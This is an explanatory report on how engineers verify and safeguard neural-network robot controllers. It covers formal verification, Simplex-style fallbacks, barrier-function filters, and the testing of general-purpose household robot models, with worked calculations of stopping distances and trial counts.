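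A policy for a walking robot might take 48 sensor readings and have hidden layers of 512, 256 and 128 neurons, a common design for robots trained in simulation. It would have about 191,000 parameters, 14 times as many as one ACAS Xu network, but the number of inputs is a bigger obstacle to verification. If a tool divides the range of each input in half, the ACAS Xu network's five inputs give 32 regions to examine, while the robot's 48 give about 281 trillion. A good tool would not need to examine them all, but proving something about every posture and movement of the robot would still be hard.

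The general-purpose models that control some newer robots have billions of parameters, and many are transformers. The transformers in the competition have two or three layers and classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. When engineers can't prove that a network behaves correctly, they can still search for failures, which Manganaris and colleagues call falsification, or add a runtime monitor.

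### Proving it again after retraining

Katz and colleagues found a violation of property 8. The remedy was to retrain the network, but their proofs would not cover the retrained one. Julian and colleagues could train all 45 networks in a day on four graphics processors. With Reluplex, verification would have taken about ten times as long as training, but with the 2026 tools it takes at most a quarter as long as training.

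The time needed for verification limits how often the system can change. If training takes 24 hours and verification takes six, a new version can be ready every 30 hours at best. If half of all new versions fail and need retraining, the average rises to 60 hours. Either rate is easily fast enough for a robot that receives a new network each month, but too slow for one that adjusts itself every night.

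Dividing the system into separate networks makes updates quicker to verify. Property 8 concerns one network, and only five of the competition's 186 checks apply to that network. If engineers retrained it alone, the proofs for the other 44 would still hold, and the new checks would take less than ten minutes. The engineers would still need to repeat the simulations of the whole system. Before starting any proof, they could run the old counterexample through the new network, which would reveal within a fraction of a second if the fault was still there.

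Sometimes a proof can cover an update before anyone makes it. In the corridor example, y was at most 1 and the limit was 1.1. Suppose retraining changes the last equation to y = w₁a + w₂b. As long as both weights are between 0 and 1.1, y cannot exceed 1.1, so a maker could prove this once and allow any update within that range. If w₁ rose to 1.2, the property would fail at x = 1. Ladner and colleagues cite two papers by Zubair and colleagues, from 2025 and 2026, that develop proofs of this kind for larger networks. The permitted range is likely to be narrow in a deep network, because a small change in an early layer can grow as it passes through later layers.

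Another approach is to compare the network before and after retraining. Katz and colleagues placed two copies of a network side by side to test whether similar inputs always gave similar outputs. A tool could pair the old and new networks in the same way, give both the same input and check how far their scores can differ. If no score can change by more than 0.1, any advisory that previously led by more than 0.2 is still chosen. But this doubles the number of neurons to check, and Katz and colleagues completed their side-by-side test only on small networks.

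A verifier can also reuse the splits that worked last time. In the corridor example, dividing the problem at x = 0 would still be enough after a small change to the weights. Reusing splits will not always save time, because networks that behave alike can differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. Ladner and colleagues describe a tool called Relusplitter that makes a network harder to verify without changing any of its outputs, and retraining could do something similar by accident.

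Another advantage of ACAS Xu is that every aircraft can use the same networks, so one set of proofs covers them all. Household robots that adapted to their owners would each need their own proofs. If 10,000 homes had different networks and each took six hours to verify, each round of updates would require 60,000 hours of computing. Verification would take much less computing if each robot kept most of its networks frozen and adapted only a small one, such as one that sets how loudly the robot speaks to Ruth.

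## A learned running controller on a four-legged robot, with a safety fallback

Current tools can prove little about a neural network that makes a four-legged robot run, because such a network has far more inputs than the ACAS Xu networks. Engineers can instead leave it unverified and add a second controller that takes over when a collision seems likely. *Agile But Safe* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system for the Unitree Go1, a commercial robot weighing about 12 kg. The robot ran among obstacles at up to 3.1 metres per second (about 7 miles per hour), while most comparable robots stayed below 1 metre per second for safety.

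The fallback is a kind of runtime monitor, so in principle it offers assurance even if the maker keeps changing the fast controller.

### Why engineers stopped designing the gait by hand

A hand-designed controller chooses the robot's next movement by solving equations for how its body moves, many times a second. He et al. explain that these controllers work poorly outdoors because feet slip in ways the simplified equations leave out, and because the calculations are too slow for fast running. Earlier systems that included obstacles in the calculation moved at less than 0.5 m/s.

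The Go1's running policy learned by trial and error in 1,280 simulated worlds at once. It gained points for reaching a goal and running fast, and lost points for collisions. The simulator varied the friction, the robot's weight and its sensor errors, so the policy could not depend on one exact model. It also disturbed the motors at random. When the policy was trained without these disturbances, the real robot hit its head on the ground while running. The finished policy produces a gallop and reached 3.1 m/s on the real robot, compared with 2.5 m/s for a policy trained by an earlier method.

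But a penalty for collisions does not cap how often they happen. The running policy's collision rate in simulation was 21.7%. It rose to 26.1% when He and colleagues doubled the reward for speed, and fell to 15.5% when they halved the reward.

### Two policies and a learned switch

The complete system has four neural networks, all trained in simulation and then frozen. They work together as follows:

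1. One network converts images from a depth camera into distances to the nearest obstacles in 11 directions, covering 90 degrees in front of the robot.
2. A second network, the switch, uses those distances, the robot's velocity and the position of the goal to produce a danger score between −1 and 1.
3. While the score is below −0.05, the running policy stays in control.
4. Otherwise, the software searches for a forward, sideways and turning speed that would bring the score back below −0.05 while taking the robot as close to the goal as possible. A recovery policy, trained to change speed quickly, carries this out. It may drop the robot onto its knees to brake harder.
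5. When the score falls below −0.05 again, the running policy resumes.

Apart from a small adjustment for training, the ideal score for a state s is

V(s) = max{ c(s), min{ g(s), V(s′) } }

where c is 1 in a collision and −1 otherwise, g is negative at the goal and positive elsewhere, and s′ is the next state if the running policy stays in control. Suppose the robot is one step from the goal, where the score is −0.5, and g is currently 0.5. The score now is max{ −1, min{ 0.5, −0.5 } } = −0.5, so the running policy continues. If the next step would cause a collision, V(s′) is 1, the score now is 0.5, and the recovery policy takes over. The same calculation carries the warning back to earlier steps.

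Nobody can calculate this score for every state of a real robot, so He and colleagues trained the switch to approximate it from 200,000 simulated runs.

### How often the robot collided

He and colleagues tested each design in simulation with eight obstacles in a 5.5 by 4 metre area. They trained each design three times and averaged the results.

| Design | Reached the goal | Collided | Ran out of time | Average speed when successful |
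|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running policy alone | 77.3% | 21.7% | 1.0% | 2.39 m/s |
| Running policy with fallback | 79.1% | 5.7% | 15.2% | 2.08 m/s |
| The same, with half the reward for speed | 85.8% | 2.9% | 11.3% | 1.87 m/s |
| One policy trained to limit collisions, without fallback | 77.4% | 9.1% | 13.5% | 1.41 m/s |

The fallback prevented about three-quarters of the collisions, but the robot reached its goal barely more often, because it failed to arrive in time in most of the runs where a collision was prevented. Around people, arriving late is much better than colliding, but a buyer who saw only the success rates would think the fallback had barely helped.

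The result also depends on how the researchers labelled the training data for the switch. They marked the last ten steps before each collision as increasingly dangerous. Without these graded labels, the system collided in 14.7% of runs instead of 5.7%.

On each of three real courses, two indoors and one outdoors, the robot reached its goal in at least nine of ten attempts. In a dim corridor it collided once, because the camera network had missed some objects. The switch cannot respond to an obstacle that the camera network doesn't detect. Ten runs without a collision are also limited evidence, since at 95% confidence the true collision rate could still be as high as about one in four.

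### The Simplex architecture

The general arrangement predates learned running and was developed by the computer scientist Lui Sha, under the name Simplex, for control systems that had to stay dependable while engineers upgraded them. An early account is Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi's *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (1995). Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes Simplex as a way to combine the safety of one algorithm with the features of another.

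Foo's summary of Sha's 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* explains why the fallback should be simple. Having one simple, reliable component that can perform the critical functions matters more than building several different versions of a complex program, which may or may not make a system more reliable. In Sha's example, a complex new program sorts a list and a checker examines the result. If the result is wrong, a simple program that engineers have proved correct sorts the list instead, so the final list is right however bad the new program is.

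A computer can sort a list again, but a robot can't undo a collision, so the switch has to act early:

1. The unverified controller proposes an action.
2. The switch works out all the states that the robot could be in a moment later, allowing for errors and disturbances.
3. If the trusted controller could keep the robot safe from every one of those states, the robot carries out the action.
4. If not, the trusted controller takes over immediately, while it can still recover.

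As with the safety certificates for small control systems, a robot that starts in a recoverable state stays in one, because every permitted action and every action of the trusted controller leads to another recoverable state. This proof does not depend on how the unverified controller behaves, so the maker could replace that controller, or let it learn every night, without repeating the proof.

Agile But Safe has the same layout but not the proof. Its fallback and its switch are both unverified neural networks. The score also predicts whether the running policy will fail, not whether the recovery policy can still succeed. If the score rises too late, the recovery policy will take over in a state from which it cannot recover. The low collision rates are therefore evidence of safety only in conditions like those tested.

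Engineers also have to retrain the switch whenever they adjust the running policy whose failures it learned to predict, as Lin, Peng and Bansal (2024) point out in *One Filter to Deploy Them All*. This removes much of the flexibility that makes Simplex attractive.

### How much room a robot needs to stop

A switching rule for a robot near people can be simple enough to check by hand. Suppose the robot moves at 1.5 m/s, takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes at 3 m/s².

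Distance before braking: 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.15 m

Distance while braking: 1.5² ÷ (2 × 3) = 0.375 m

Total: 0.525 m

Stopping takes 0.1 + 1.5 ÷ 3 = 0.6 seconds. A person walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s covers another 0.96 m in that time, so the robot must start its emergency stop while the gap is at least 1.49 m. If the switch checks the gap 50 times a second, the robot and the person can come 6 cm closer between checks, so the threshold should be about 1.55 m.

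The rule works for any method of choosing where to go, including one that changes daily, as long as the robot keeps to 1.5 m/s. But the rule depends heavily on the numbers.

| Assumption | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| Original values | 1.49 m |
| Reaction takes 0.3 seconds | 2.11 m |
| Robot runs at 3.1 m/s | 3.73 m |
| Slippery floor reduces braking to 1 m/s² | 3.84 m |

If the switch assumes good grip and the floor is slippery, the robot starts braking at 1.49 m and is still moving at about 1.1 m/s when it hits the person. Even with correct numbers, the rule shows only that the robot will have stopped by the time they meet, so the person could still walk into it and fall.

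### Shielding and barrier functions

*Shield-Loco* (Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues, 2026) compares several related ways to protect a walking robot. In shielding, the software simulates the outcome of the proposed action and uses a recovery controller if it predicts a violation. Shielding is close to Simplex, and its main weakness is that recovery controllers tend to be cautious and ignore the task.

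A control barrier function changes the proposed action gradually. Engineers define a quantity h that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of safety, then limit how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

Suppose a robot must stay at least half a metre from a wall. If d is its distance from the wall in metres, then h = d − 0.5. Approaching at speed v makes h fall at rate v, so with α = 1 the rule becomes v ≤ d − 0.5. The robot may approach at up to 1.5 m/s from two metres away and 0.5 m/s from one metre away, and it must stop at half a metre. If the learned controller proposes 1.2 m/s when the robot is one metre from the wall, the filter reduces the speed to 0.5 m/s, whereas a proposal of 0.3 m/s would pass through unchanged.

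The calculation assumes that the robot can change speed instantly, which a running robot cannot do. Shirwatkar and colleagues explain that a valid barrier function is very hard to construct for a machine whose feet keep touching and leaving the ground, and that contacts missing from the model can break the guarantee. In the 2026 study *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, a wheeled robot with a learned barrier function avoided pedestrians in all ten trials, but h briefly became negative. Possible causes included wheel slip and late or noisy sensor readings. Because the robot had a 5 cm safety margin, a slightly negative value did not mean a collision.

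A third method, reachability analysis, calculates in advance whether the robot can avoid an obstacle from each state, even under the worst disturbance allowed. Lin and colleagues did this on a grid of 600,000 points for a robot described by three variables: its two position coordinates and its heading. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) describes a similar robot with 36 variables. A grid with 100 values for each variable would have 10⁷² points, so engineers have to simplify the model of the robot or train a network to approximate the answer.

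Shirwatkar and colleagues' own filter simulates the whole body and searches for safer places to put the feet. It assumes that the position of every obstacle is already known. In simulation, it greatly reduced contact with obstacles but did not eliminate it. Such a filter can fail partly because the walking policy doesn't always put a foot where the filter specifies.

### A slippery floor and a moving crowd

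Lin and colleagues tested Agile But Safe on a real Go1 in a small maze. On a normal floor, the robot collided in one of ten runs. When they put an oil-soaked tarpaulin in front of the first obstacle, it collided in eight of ten, compared with nine of ten for the running policy alone. The fallback started too late to stop the robot from sliding.

They then protected the same running policy with their own filter, a network trained on reachability calculations. The filter compares where the robot has gone over the last two seconds with where it should have gone, and becomes more cautious if the difference is large. In ten runs on the slippery course with this filter, the robot collided once and ran out of time once. The filter can still fail if the robot slips and hits something before the filter updates its estimate.

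This filter is also closer to what Simplex is meant to provide, because it needs no retraining for each controller. Lin and colleagues tested it with five combinations of planning and walking software, two of which headed straight for the goal without avoiding obstacles. Across all five, collisions fell from 31 to 1 per 50 runs on the normal floor and from 48 to 9 per 50 runs on the slippery one. Combinations with a hand-designed walking controller succeeded about as often as those with a learned one, so the advantage of learning may be small on flat floors at moderate speeds.

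Moving obstacles are another problem for Agile But Safe, because its switch was trained only on stationary ones. He and colleagues warn that the robot may be hit by anything that moves faster than the recovery policy can. They trained that policy on commands of up to 1.5 m/s, so a person walking at 1.6 m/s could catch the robot as it backed away.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Agile Navigation in Crowded Environments for Quadruped Robots*, compared this controller in simulation with newer and older methods. These included their own system, VOP-Nav, which predicts which speeds are safe in each direction, and ORCA, a fixed geometric rule for avoiding collisions. In this test, ORCA received the exact position and velocity of every obstacle.

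| Method | Collided, crowded square | Ran out of time, crowded square | Collided, slower obstacles | Ran out of time, slower obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agile But Safe | 44.2% | 2.7% | 13.8% | 2.3% |
| ORCA | 19.9% | 3.1% | 2.3% | 31.1% |
| VOP-Nav | 15.7% | 0.7% | 6.1% | 1.7% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Agile But Safe. Wu and colleagues retrained its running policy for moving obstacles but kept the original switch, because they could not train a new one successfully in their simulation. The switch was therefore still predicting the old policy's failures.

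VOP-Nav had the fewest collisions in the crowded square, but it has no fallback, so an inspector has no separate component to check. Its predictions inform the running policy, which does not have to follow them. Wu and colleagues chose this design because enforcing imperfect predictions could make the robot too cautious or require movements it can't make. In the square, about 24% of the speed range that the network marked as safe was unsafe.

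In 30 real-world trials, people deliberately got in the way of a robot running VOP-Nav. The robot succeeded in all 15 indoor trials, where a motion-capture system tracked it precisely. Outdoors, it succeeded in 12 of 15 trials, collided in two and ran out of time in one. Wu and colleagues attribute the collisions mainly to errors in the robot's estimate of its own position.

### When stopping is the wrong response

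The stopping-distance rule treats a stationary robot as safe. In one of Wu and colleagues' simulations, ORCA left the robot stuck in a corner, and it collided when two moving obstacles closed in. A robot that freezes on a stairway or in a fire exit could also endanger people who need to get past.

Some tasks have a point after which stopping is more dangerous than continuing. In *Winning a Won Game*, a four-legged robot has to jump across a 25 cm gap. The robot rarely completed the jump with a filter designed only to avoid failure, but succeeded much more often with one that also required it to reach the far side and land safely.

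Standing still doesn't help against a thrown ball either. *Geometry-Aware Predictive Safety Filters on Humanoids* (2025) describes a filter that makes a robot turn its narrow side towards the ball while moving out of the way. *Layered Safety* (2026) tested a four-legged robot against thrown balls and found that failures were more frequent when the balls were harder to avoid. More capable fallbacks are also more complex, so they lose some of the simplicity that made Sha's trusted component easy to verify.

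### What caution costs

In simulation, the Agile But Safe running policy had a collision rate of 9% with Lin and colleagues' filter, compared with 20% with its original fallback. But average speed fell from 2.03 to 1.22 m/s, and the filter was active 59% of the time, compared with 3% for the original fallback.

Lin and colleagues also measured how large a safety margin their network needed. With a margin of 0.49 m, the network overestimated safety by more than the margin in no more than 1% of validation cases. Reducing this to 0.1% required a margin of 0.99 m. These figures come from simulation, and they acknowledge that the guarantee may not carry over to the real world. Even the smaller margin would be a problem in a house, because a robot in the middle of an 80 cm doorway is only 40 cm from the frame on each side. In narrow corridors, they removed the margin and ignored laser readings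 from outside a 90-degree cone in front of the robot. This let the robot get through, but with less protection.

Filters can also affect how well a robot moves. In *Model-Informed Safe Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion via Step-to-Step Prediction* (2026), a filter that kept a two-legged robot's feet apart removed all measured violations in one trial, but the robot swayed more and took longer to settle. This drawback may be smaller if the robot trains with the filter in place. *SEA-Nav* (2026) reports that removing a barrier-function filter from its training design made the robot less safe and less likely to complete its task.

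### Harms that no limit describes

A monitor can enforce only limits expressed in quantities it measures. Lin and colleagues' filter represents the robot by its position and heading, so it can enforce a minimum distance from a wall but not a rule against falling over or spilling hot soup. Engineers could add variables for the robot's tilt or the soup, but each would make the analysis harder.

Other requirements are hard to express in terms of any variables. A robot that ran towards Ruth and stopped ten centimetres away would satisfy a rule that it must stop before reaching her. If she stepped back in alarm and fell, the monitor would still report no violation.

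## Household and factory robots run by large general-purpose models

Every robot described so far has a narrow job that its engineers chose in advance. Ruth might prefer one that could clear the table, put away the laundry and fetch her glasses, even in a kitchen its maker has never seen. Several companies are trying to build such robots around a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that turns camera images and an instruction in ordinary language into movement. These models could meet needs that nobody listed beforehand, which the tutoring robots could not do, but they leave an inspector with very little to check before release.

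### From camera images to movement

Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, describe a model that the company Physical Intelligence built for wheeled robots with two arms. Each robot has four cameras, a gripper on each arm and a torso that moves up and down. If somebody tells it to put the dishes in the sink, it works as follows:

1. The model receives the camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and the instruction.
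2. It writes a short subtask in words, such as "pick up the cup".
3. A smaller network attached to the model takes the subtask and the latest images. It starts from random numbers and refines them in ten steps into 50 successive targets for the arms, grippers, torso and wheels.
4. Simple controllers move the motors towards these targets at a rate of 50 a second, so one batch covers about a second.
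5. The robot takes new images and the process repeats, with new subtasks less often than new movements.

In slightly simplified notation, Black and colleagues write the two stages as a product of probabilities:

π( a, s | o, ℓ ) = π( a | o, s ) × π( s | o, ℓ )

Here o is what the robot senses, ℓ is the instruction, s is the subtask and a is the series of movements. The last term gives the probability of each subtask, given the instruction. The term before it gives the probability of each series of movements, given the subtask. It does not include ℓ, so the network that moves the arms never receives the original instruction. Suppose Tom says, "Clear the counter, but don't touch Mum's tablets." The movement network might receive only "pick up the cup". Tom's prohibition can influence which subtasks the model writes, but unless a subtask mentions the tablets, the movement network has no instruction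 to avoid them as the arm reaches for the cup.

π0.5 learned from examples in two stages. The first combined recordings of many kinds of robot with captioned pictures and other material from the web, and only 2.4% of its examples showed mobile robots doing housework. The second concentrated on housework. The mobile-robot recordings totalled about 400 hours, from about 100 homes. All the training that Black and colleagues describe takes place before the robot enters a test home, so the model is frozen when in use. Physical Intelligence improves its models by training new ones, as it did when it developed π0.5 from an earlier model, π0.

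### Why an inspector has no list of behaviours

π0.5 has no equivalent of the Care-O-bot's list of 31 behaviours. A subtask can be any phrase the model can write, and "pick up the plate" leads to a different movement in every kitchen. One second of movement takes at least 900 numbers, 18 or 19 for each of the 50 steps. More than two billion parameters together determine when the robot starts or stops doing something, about 180,000 times as many as in one of the aircraft networks. The main part of the model is a transformer with 18 layers, while the transformers in the 2026 verification competition had two or three.

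The robot may act differently in the same scene because each batch of movements starts from random numbers. Engineers could use the same random numbers each time, which would help them reproduce a fault. This would do less to make the robot predictable, because a camera never captures exactly the same image twice.

π0.5 has no separate software for planning a safe path or detecting collisions. Its targets go directly to the motor controllers, so there is no simpler component that an inspector could verify in place of the network. A maker could add a fallback controller like those for four-legged robots.

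### What the robot did in three unfamiliar homes

Black and colleagues tested π0.5 in three real homes that were not in its training data. The robots had to put dishes in a sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket. Many tasks took two to five minutes. Black and colleagues averaged the results over ten trials for each task in each home, about 90 trials in all. They report that the robots consistently succeeded at a variety of tasks in each home and performed about as well there as in the mock rooms used for larger experiments. In longer demonstrations, the robots cleaned a whole kitchen or bedroom in 10 to 15 minutes.

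The scores measure progress through a task, not the share of trials that went perfectly. In the dishes task, the robot earns one point for picking up each of four dishes and another for placing it in the sink. It would score 50% if it picked up all four and dropped them on the floor, and 88% if it put three in the sink but smashed the fourth after picking it up. The scoring rules deduct nothing for breakages or collisions. Black and colleagues also removed trials they had cancelled because of robot failures, time limits or other causes. This is reasonable for comparing two models, but a safety case would have to count the robot failures.

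The experiments provide good evidence of flexibility. Black and colleagues trained versions of the model on data from between 3 and 104 locations and tested them in mock homes. Average performance generally rose with the number of locations. The version trained on 104 locations did about as well as one whose training included the test homes, so being in an unfamiliar home made little difference to its performance on average.

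Unfamiliar objects were harder. In another test, the robot had to pick out a named object from several on a kitchen counter. It did better when its training data covered more locations, but it improved more slowly with kinds of object missing from that data. One of these was a pill bottle, which may be the most important object in Ruth's kitchen.

### How many clean trials a claim needs

Suppose a robot fails on a fraction p of its attempts. The probability that it completes n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with n clean trials at 95% confidence, set this probability to 5%:

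(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

| Clean trials | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 90 | 3.3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

(For ten trials the shortcut gives 30%, so the table uses the exact figure.)

Even if all 90 trials in the real homes had been flawless, the robot's true failure rate could still have been as high as 1 in 30. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. At four minutes each, one robot would need 83 days of continuous running, and someone would have to put the dishes back on the counter after every trial. A single failure would raise the total to about 47,000 trials.

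Whether a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 tasks is good enough depends on the kind of failure. A robot that performs 20 tasks a day would fail about once every 500 days, which is fine if it only drops a sock. But 10,000 such robots would fail about 20 times a day, which would be intolerable if each failure injured somebody.

### Why a new home or a new model weakens the evidence

The 3/n rule applies only if the trials are independent and resemble the robot's future work. Ten trials in one kitchen share the same counter, lighting and dishes, so they are not independent tests of how the robot handles kitchens in general. Suppose some homes contain a feature that makes the robot fail every time, such as a glass table that its cameras miss. If the robot succeeds in three homes chosen at random, up to 63% of all homes could still have that feature, at 95% confidence, however many trials the researchers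 run in each. To show at the same confidence that fewer than one home in 100 has such a feature, the robot would have to succeed in all of about 300 randomly chosen homes.

When the maker trains a new model, the count starts again, because every parameter may have changed. In Black and colleagues' own experiments, leaving the web data out of training did not significantly change the average score on household tasks, but it made the robot significantly worse at following instructions about unfamiliar kinds of object. A maker who repeated only the household tasks would have missed the decline.

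With ten robots working around the clock, 30,000 four-minute trials would take just over eight days, so a large company could repeat them for every release. Finding 300 new homes each time would be much harder. The maker could instead collect evidence from customers. Ten thousand robots doing 20 tasks a day would complete 30,000 tasks in under four hours. However, customers would bear the risk of a bad update, and the count would mean little unless somebody noticed and reported failures.

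### Turning an instruction into something a planner can check

Engineers can also have the large model interpret language and images and produce an explicit description of the task, which ordinary planning software can then reason about. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026), a doctoral thesis from Brown University, develops this approach to address the "capability–assurance gap". Capability is what a robot can accomplish, and across what range of tasks and conditions. Assurance is the evidence and reasoning that support confidence in its behaviour under stated conditions. A high success rate shows capability, but it does not establish that the robot respected every constraint on a particular occasion.

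The first of the three systems in the thesis is LIMP. The robot begins by touring the building and making a three-dimensional map from its camera images. Suppose somebody then asks it to take a green plush toy to the whiteboard in front of the toy:

1. A language model translates the instruction into temporal logic.
2. The software shows the user, in English, which objects and steps it has extracted, and the user can correct them.
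3. Vision models find every plush toy and whiteboard in the stored images, and the software discards those that do not fit the description.
4. A planner divides the formula into stages, marks on the map where the robot must go and what it must avoid, and searches for a route.

The formula for this instruction amounts to:

◇ ( near toy ∧ ◇ ( toy picked up ∧ ◇ ( near whiteboard ∧ ◇ toy released there ) ) )

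The nested diamonds in the formula set the order of the steps. LIMP's planner builds the plan from the formula, so the plan satisfies it without a later check. VeriPlan instead checks a plan that a language model has already proposed. VeriPlan's approach can work with plans from any source, while LIMP can enforce rules about where the robot goes because it has a map.

Quartey and his co-authors tested LIMP on 150 instructions in five real environments. They compared it with one system in which a language model lists the steps directly and another in which it writes a short program. All three used the same version of GPT-4 and the same software for finding objects and routes. The table shows how often each produced a plan that satisfied every constraint in the instruction.

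| Kind of instruction | Number | LIMP | Model lists steps | Model writes a program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed descriptions of objects | 24 | 79% | 75% | 46% |
| Complex or indirect wording | 25 | 76% | 96% | 68% |
| Simple requests to move something | 25 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Complicated ordering | 37 | 65% | 35% | 38% |
| Ordering combined with spatial descriptions | 39 | 79% | 38% | 38% |

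These percentages correspond to 118 successful plans out of 150 for LIMP, 95 for the listed steps and 82 for the programs. LIMP's advantage came from instructions about order and avoidance, such as fetching one thing while staying away from another. It did worse than the listed steps when the user only hinted at what they wanted, as Ruth may well do, for example by saying that they liked fruit and asking for something they would enjoy.

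No system could have satisfied all 37 of the instructions about ordering, because some contradict themselves, such as "Go to the counter, but never visit the counter." A formal planner has an advantage because it can establish that no plan exists and prompt the user to choose. The same check could show that Ruth and Tom have given the robot incompatible rules.

The results are for LIMP's first attempt at each translation, and Quartey reports that success rates rose after a few rounds of user correction. The language model also dates from June 2023, so a newer one would probably make fewer mistakes. But the guarantee would still be useful only if LIMP had the right formula and the right toy.

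### Watching whether the plan is working

A robot may close its gripper without grasping the book it was meant to pick up, even though the next steps of its plan depend on holding it. Quartey's system PACTS addresses this by training one network to produce both the robot's movements and a prediction of which conditions will hold as the robot carries them out. Planning software compares these predictions with what each step should achieve, and makes a new plan if they differ.

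In a simple two-dimensional simulation, a robot had to press a button to open a barrier and then push two blocks into position. With the best of four network designs, PACTS earned the full reward in all seven test runs, compared with an average of 0.83 for a network that produced only movements. Its reports about conditions were 93.8% accurate, compared with 79.4% for a separate predictor. In another run, the researchers closed the barrier while the robot was pushing a block. The software detected the change and had the robot reopen the barrier and finish the task.

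The gains were less consistent in two more realistic simulations, a kitchen task and a coffee-making task. PACTS averaged a reward of 0.96 with one design, against 0.93 for movements alone, but with another it averaged 0.91 against 0.99. The thesis also describes a demonstration in which a real robot packed coloured cubes, including combinations it had not practised, but gives no success rate.

Quartey stresses that the reports are predictions, not independent measurements. The network bases each prediction on a new image, so it can correct itself, but the same network controls the arm and reports on the result. If it misclassifies an empty gripper as full, it may make the wrong movement and give a wrong report that matches it. A pressure sensor in the gripper would provide more independent evidence.

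LIMP assumes that nothing moves, so the third system, REALM, updates the map after each task. In a simulated garden, the robot moved a ball from under a table to a place beside a conifer, and a second instruction referred to the ball beside the conifer. The software located it within 2 cm of where the first plan should have left it, 3.7 metres from its original position. But an image-generating model had produced the pictures of the garden after the move, on the assumption that the move had succeeded. The experiment therefore shows that the software can keep its map consistent, but not that it would detect that a real robot had dropped the ball.

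### Where errors survive

Suppose Tom tells such a robot, "Give Mum her tablets after she has eaten." A language model might translate this as:

◇ ( eaten ∧ ◇ given )

The formula requires the robot to give Ruth the tablets at some point after she has eaten, but it does not forbid giving them beforehand as well, so a robot that gave her one dose before lunch and another after it would satisfy the formula. Quartey warns of the same problem with an instruction to visit a kitchen and then a fridge. The correct version needs a second clause that forbids giving the tablets until she has eaten, and probably a third that limits the number of doses. Tom might not notice the omission in an English summary, just as he might not notice the deadline missing from VeriPlan's formula.

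The robot may also choose the wrong object. LIMP interprets "left" and "right" from the point where its map begins. If Ruth is facing the other way and asks for the box on the left, the robot will fetch the one on her right. Quartey identifies misclassified objects as the main source of error in this part of the system. Users can inspect the result in three dimensions but cannot correct it there. If Tom tells the robot to stay well away from an oxygen cylinder but the vision model fails to recognise it, the planner will not mark a forbidden zone around the cylinder. The robot should still avoid hitting the cylinder, because its shape is in the map, but it could pass much closer than Tom wanted.

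Some errors arise because nobody wrote the relevant rule. Tom does not tell the robot that the tablets must be today's, or not to put them on a wobbly tray. Quartey points out that facts missing from the instruction, such as a surface being unstable, can affect the outcome of a task. A maker could supply standing rules for every task, but would then have to foresee the hazards in a stranger's home, which general-purpose robots were supposed to make unnecessary.

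Extra checks help less if they all depend on the same information. Suppose the vision model labels Tom's pill bottle as Ruth's. The planner will send the robot to that bottle, the arm will pick it up, and the monitor will wrongly confirm that Ruth has received her tablets. Quartey warns that components may agree only because they share a mistake, so a maker should not multiply their error rates as though they were independent.

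Checking a robot's plans also does little to control how it moves. π0.5's written subtasks would be convenient to check, because software could compare each one with a list of rules before the movement network received it. The software could block "pick up the knife", for example, but it could not stop the arm from knocking over a kettle while carrying out "pick up the cup". The robot would need a separate limit on its movements to prevent that.

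### Robots at work behind barriers

Factories can avoid many of these difficulties by keeping people away from the robot. The Oregon company Agility has humanoid robots working inside a Plexiglas cage at a car-parts factory, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint. As long as the cage holds and the robots stop when somebody opens it, the safety of nearby workers does not depend on what the robots' software does, so the maker can change that software freely. But caged robots can't work alongside people, and a cage is no use in a home.

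Humanoids have already had accidents outside cages. Mint describes one that danced uncontrollably in a restaurant and another that kicked a small child during a performance in China. Makers say they are unaware of any serious injury or death caused by a humanoid. This is mildly reassuring, but their statement does not give the number of hours humanoids have spent near people, which is the n needed to apply the 3/n rule. Robots that work in cages or perform on stages have also had little chance to injure anyone at home.

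The number of robots in use may soon rise quickly. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a Chinese government programme, launched in June, that aims for regular deployment in representative settings by the end of 2026 and the capacity to deploy robots on the scale of 10,000. The draft plan for the 100 standards has a later target of 2028, although China's market regulator has already approved six, according to Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026). One of the six covers how humanoids perceive their surroundings, which reflections and dust in factories can disrupt, according to Xinhua.

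Researchers have also been slow to address standards. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies published between 2021 and 2025. Most focused on physical safety, such as avoiding collisions and coping with falls, and fewer dealt with cybersecurity or standards.

### Separate safety computers

Several companies are developing safety systems that run alongside the model controlling a robot, so that robots can work outside safety cages. Nvidia has announced one for humanoid robots. It uses sensor data to assess hazards and stops the robot when conditions are unsafe. Fort Robotics combines data from the robot and from devices around the workplace so that the robot can respond to a person's location and posture.

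These systems are runtime monitors, so in principle the main model could change without affecting them. But Amit Goel of Nvidia told Mint that "the safety brain and the functional brain need to talk to each other often". A safety system that has little information about the task will stop the robot too often. However, the more it relies on the main model's interpretation of the scene, the more likely it is to repeat that model's mistakes. If it uses a neural network to recognise people, somebody has to verify that network too.

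In a press release, Mantis Robotics (2026) announced the certification of an industrial arm that illustrates what established safety engineering can support. The arm has a reach of 90 cm, can move at up to 10 metres per second without a fence, and adjusts its speed when it detects nearby objects. A testing company certified its safety functions to "performance level d" of ISO 13849, an international standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls. This level corresponds to less than one dangerous failure per million hours.

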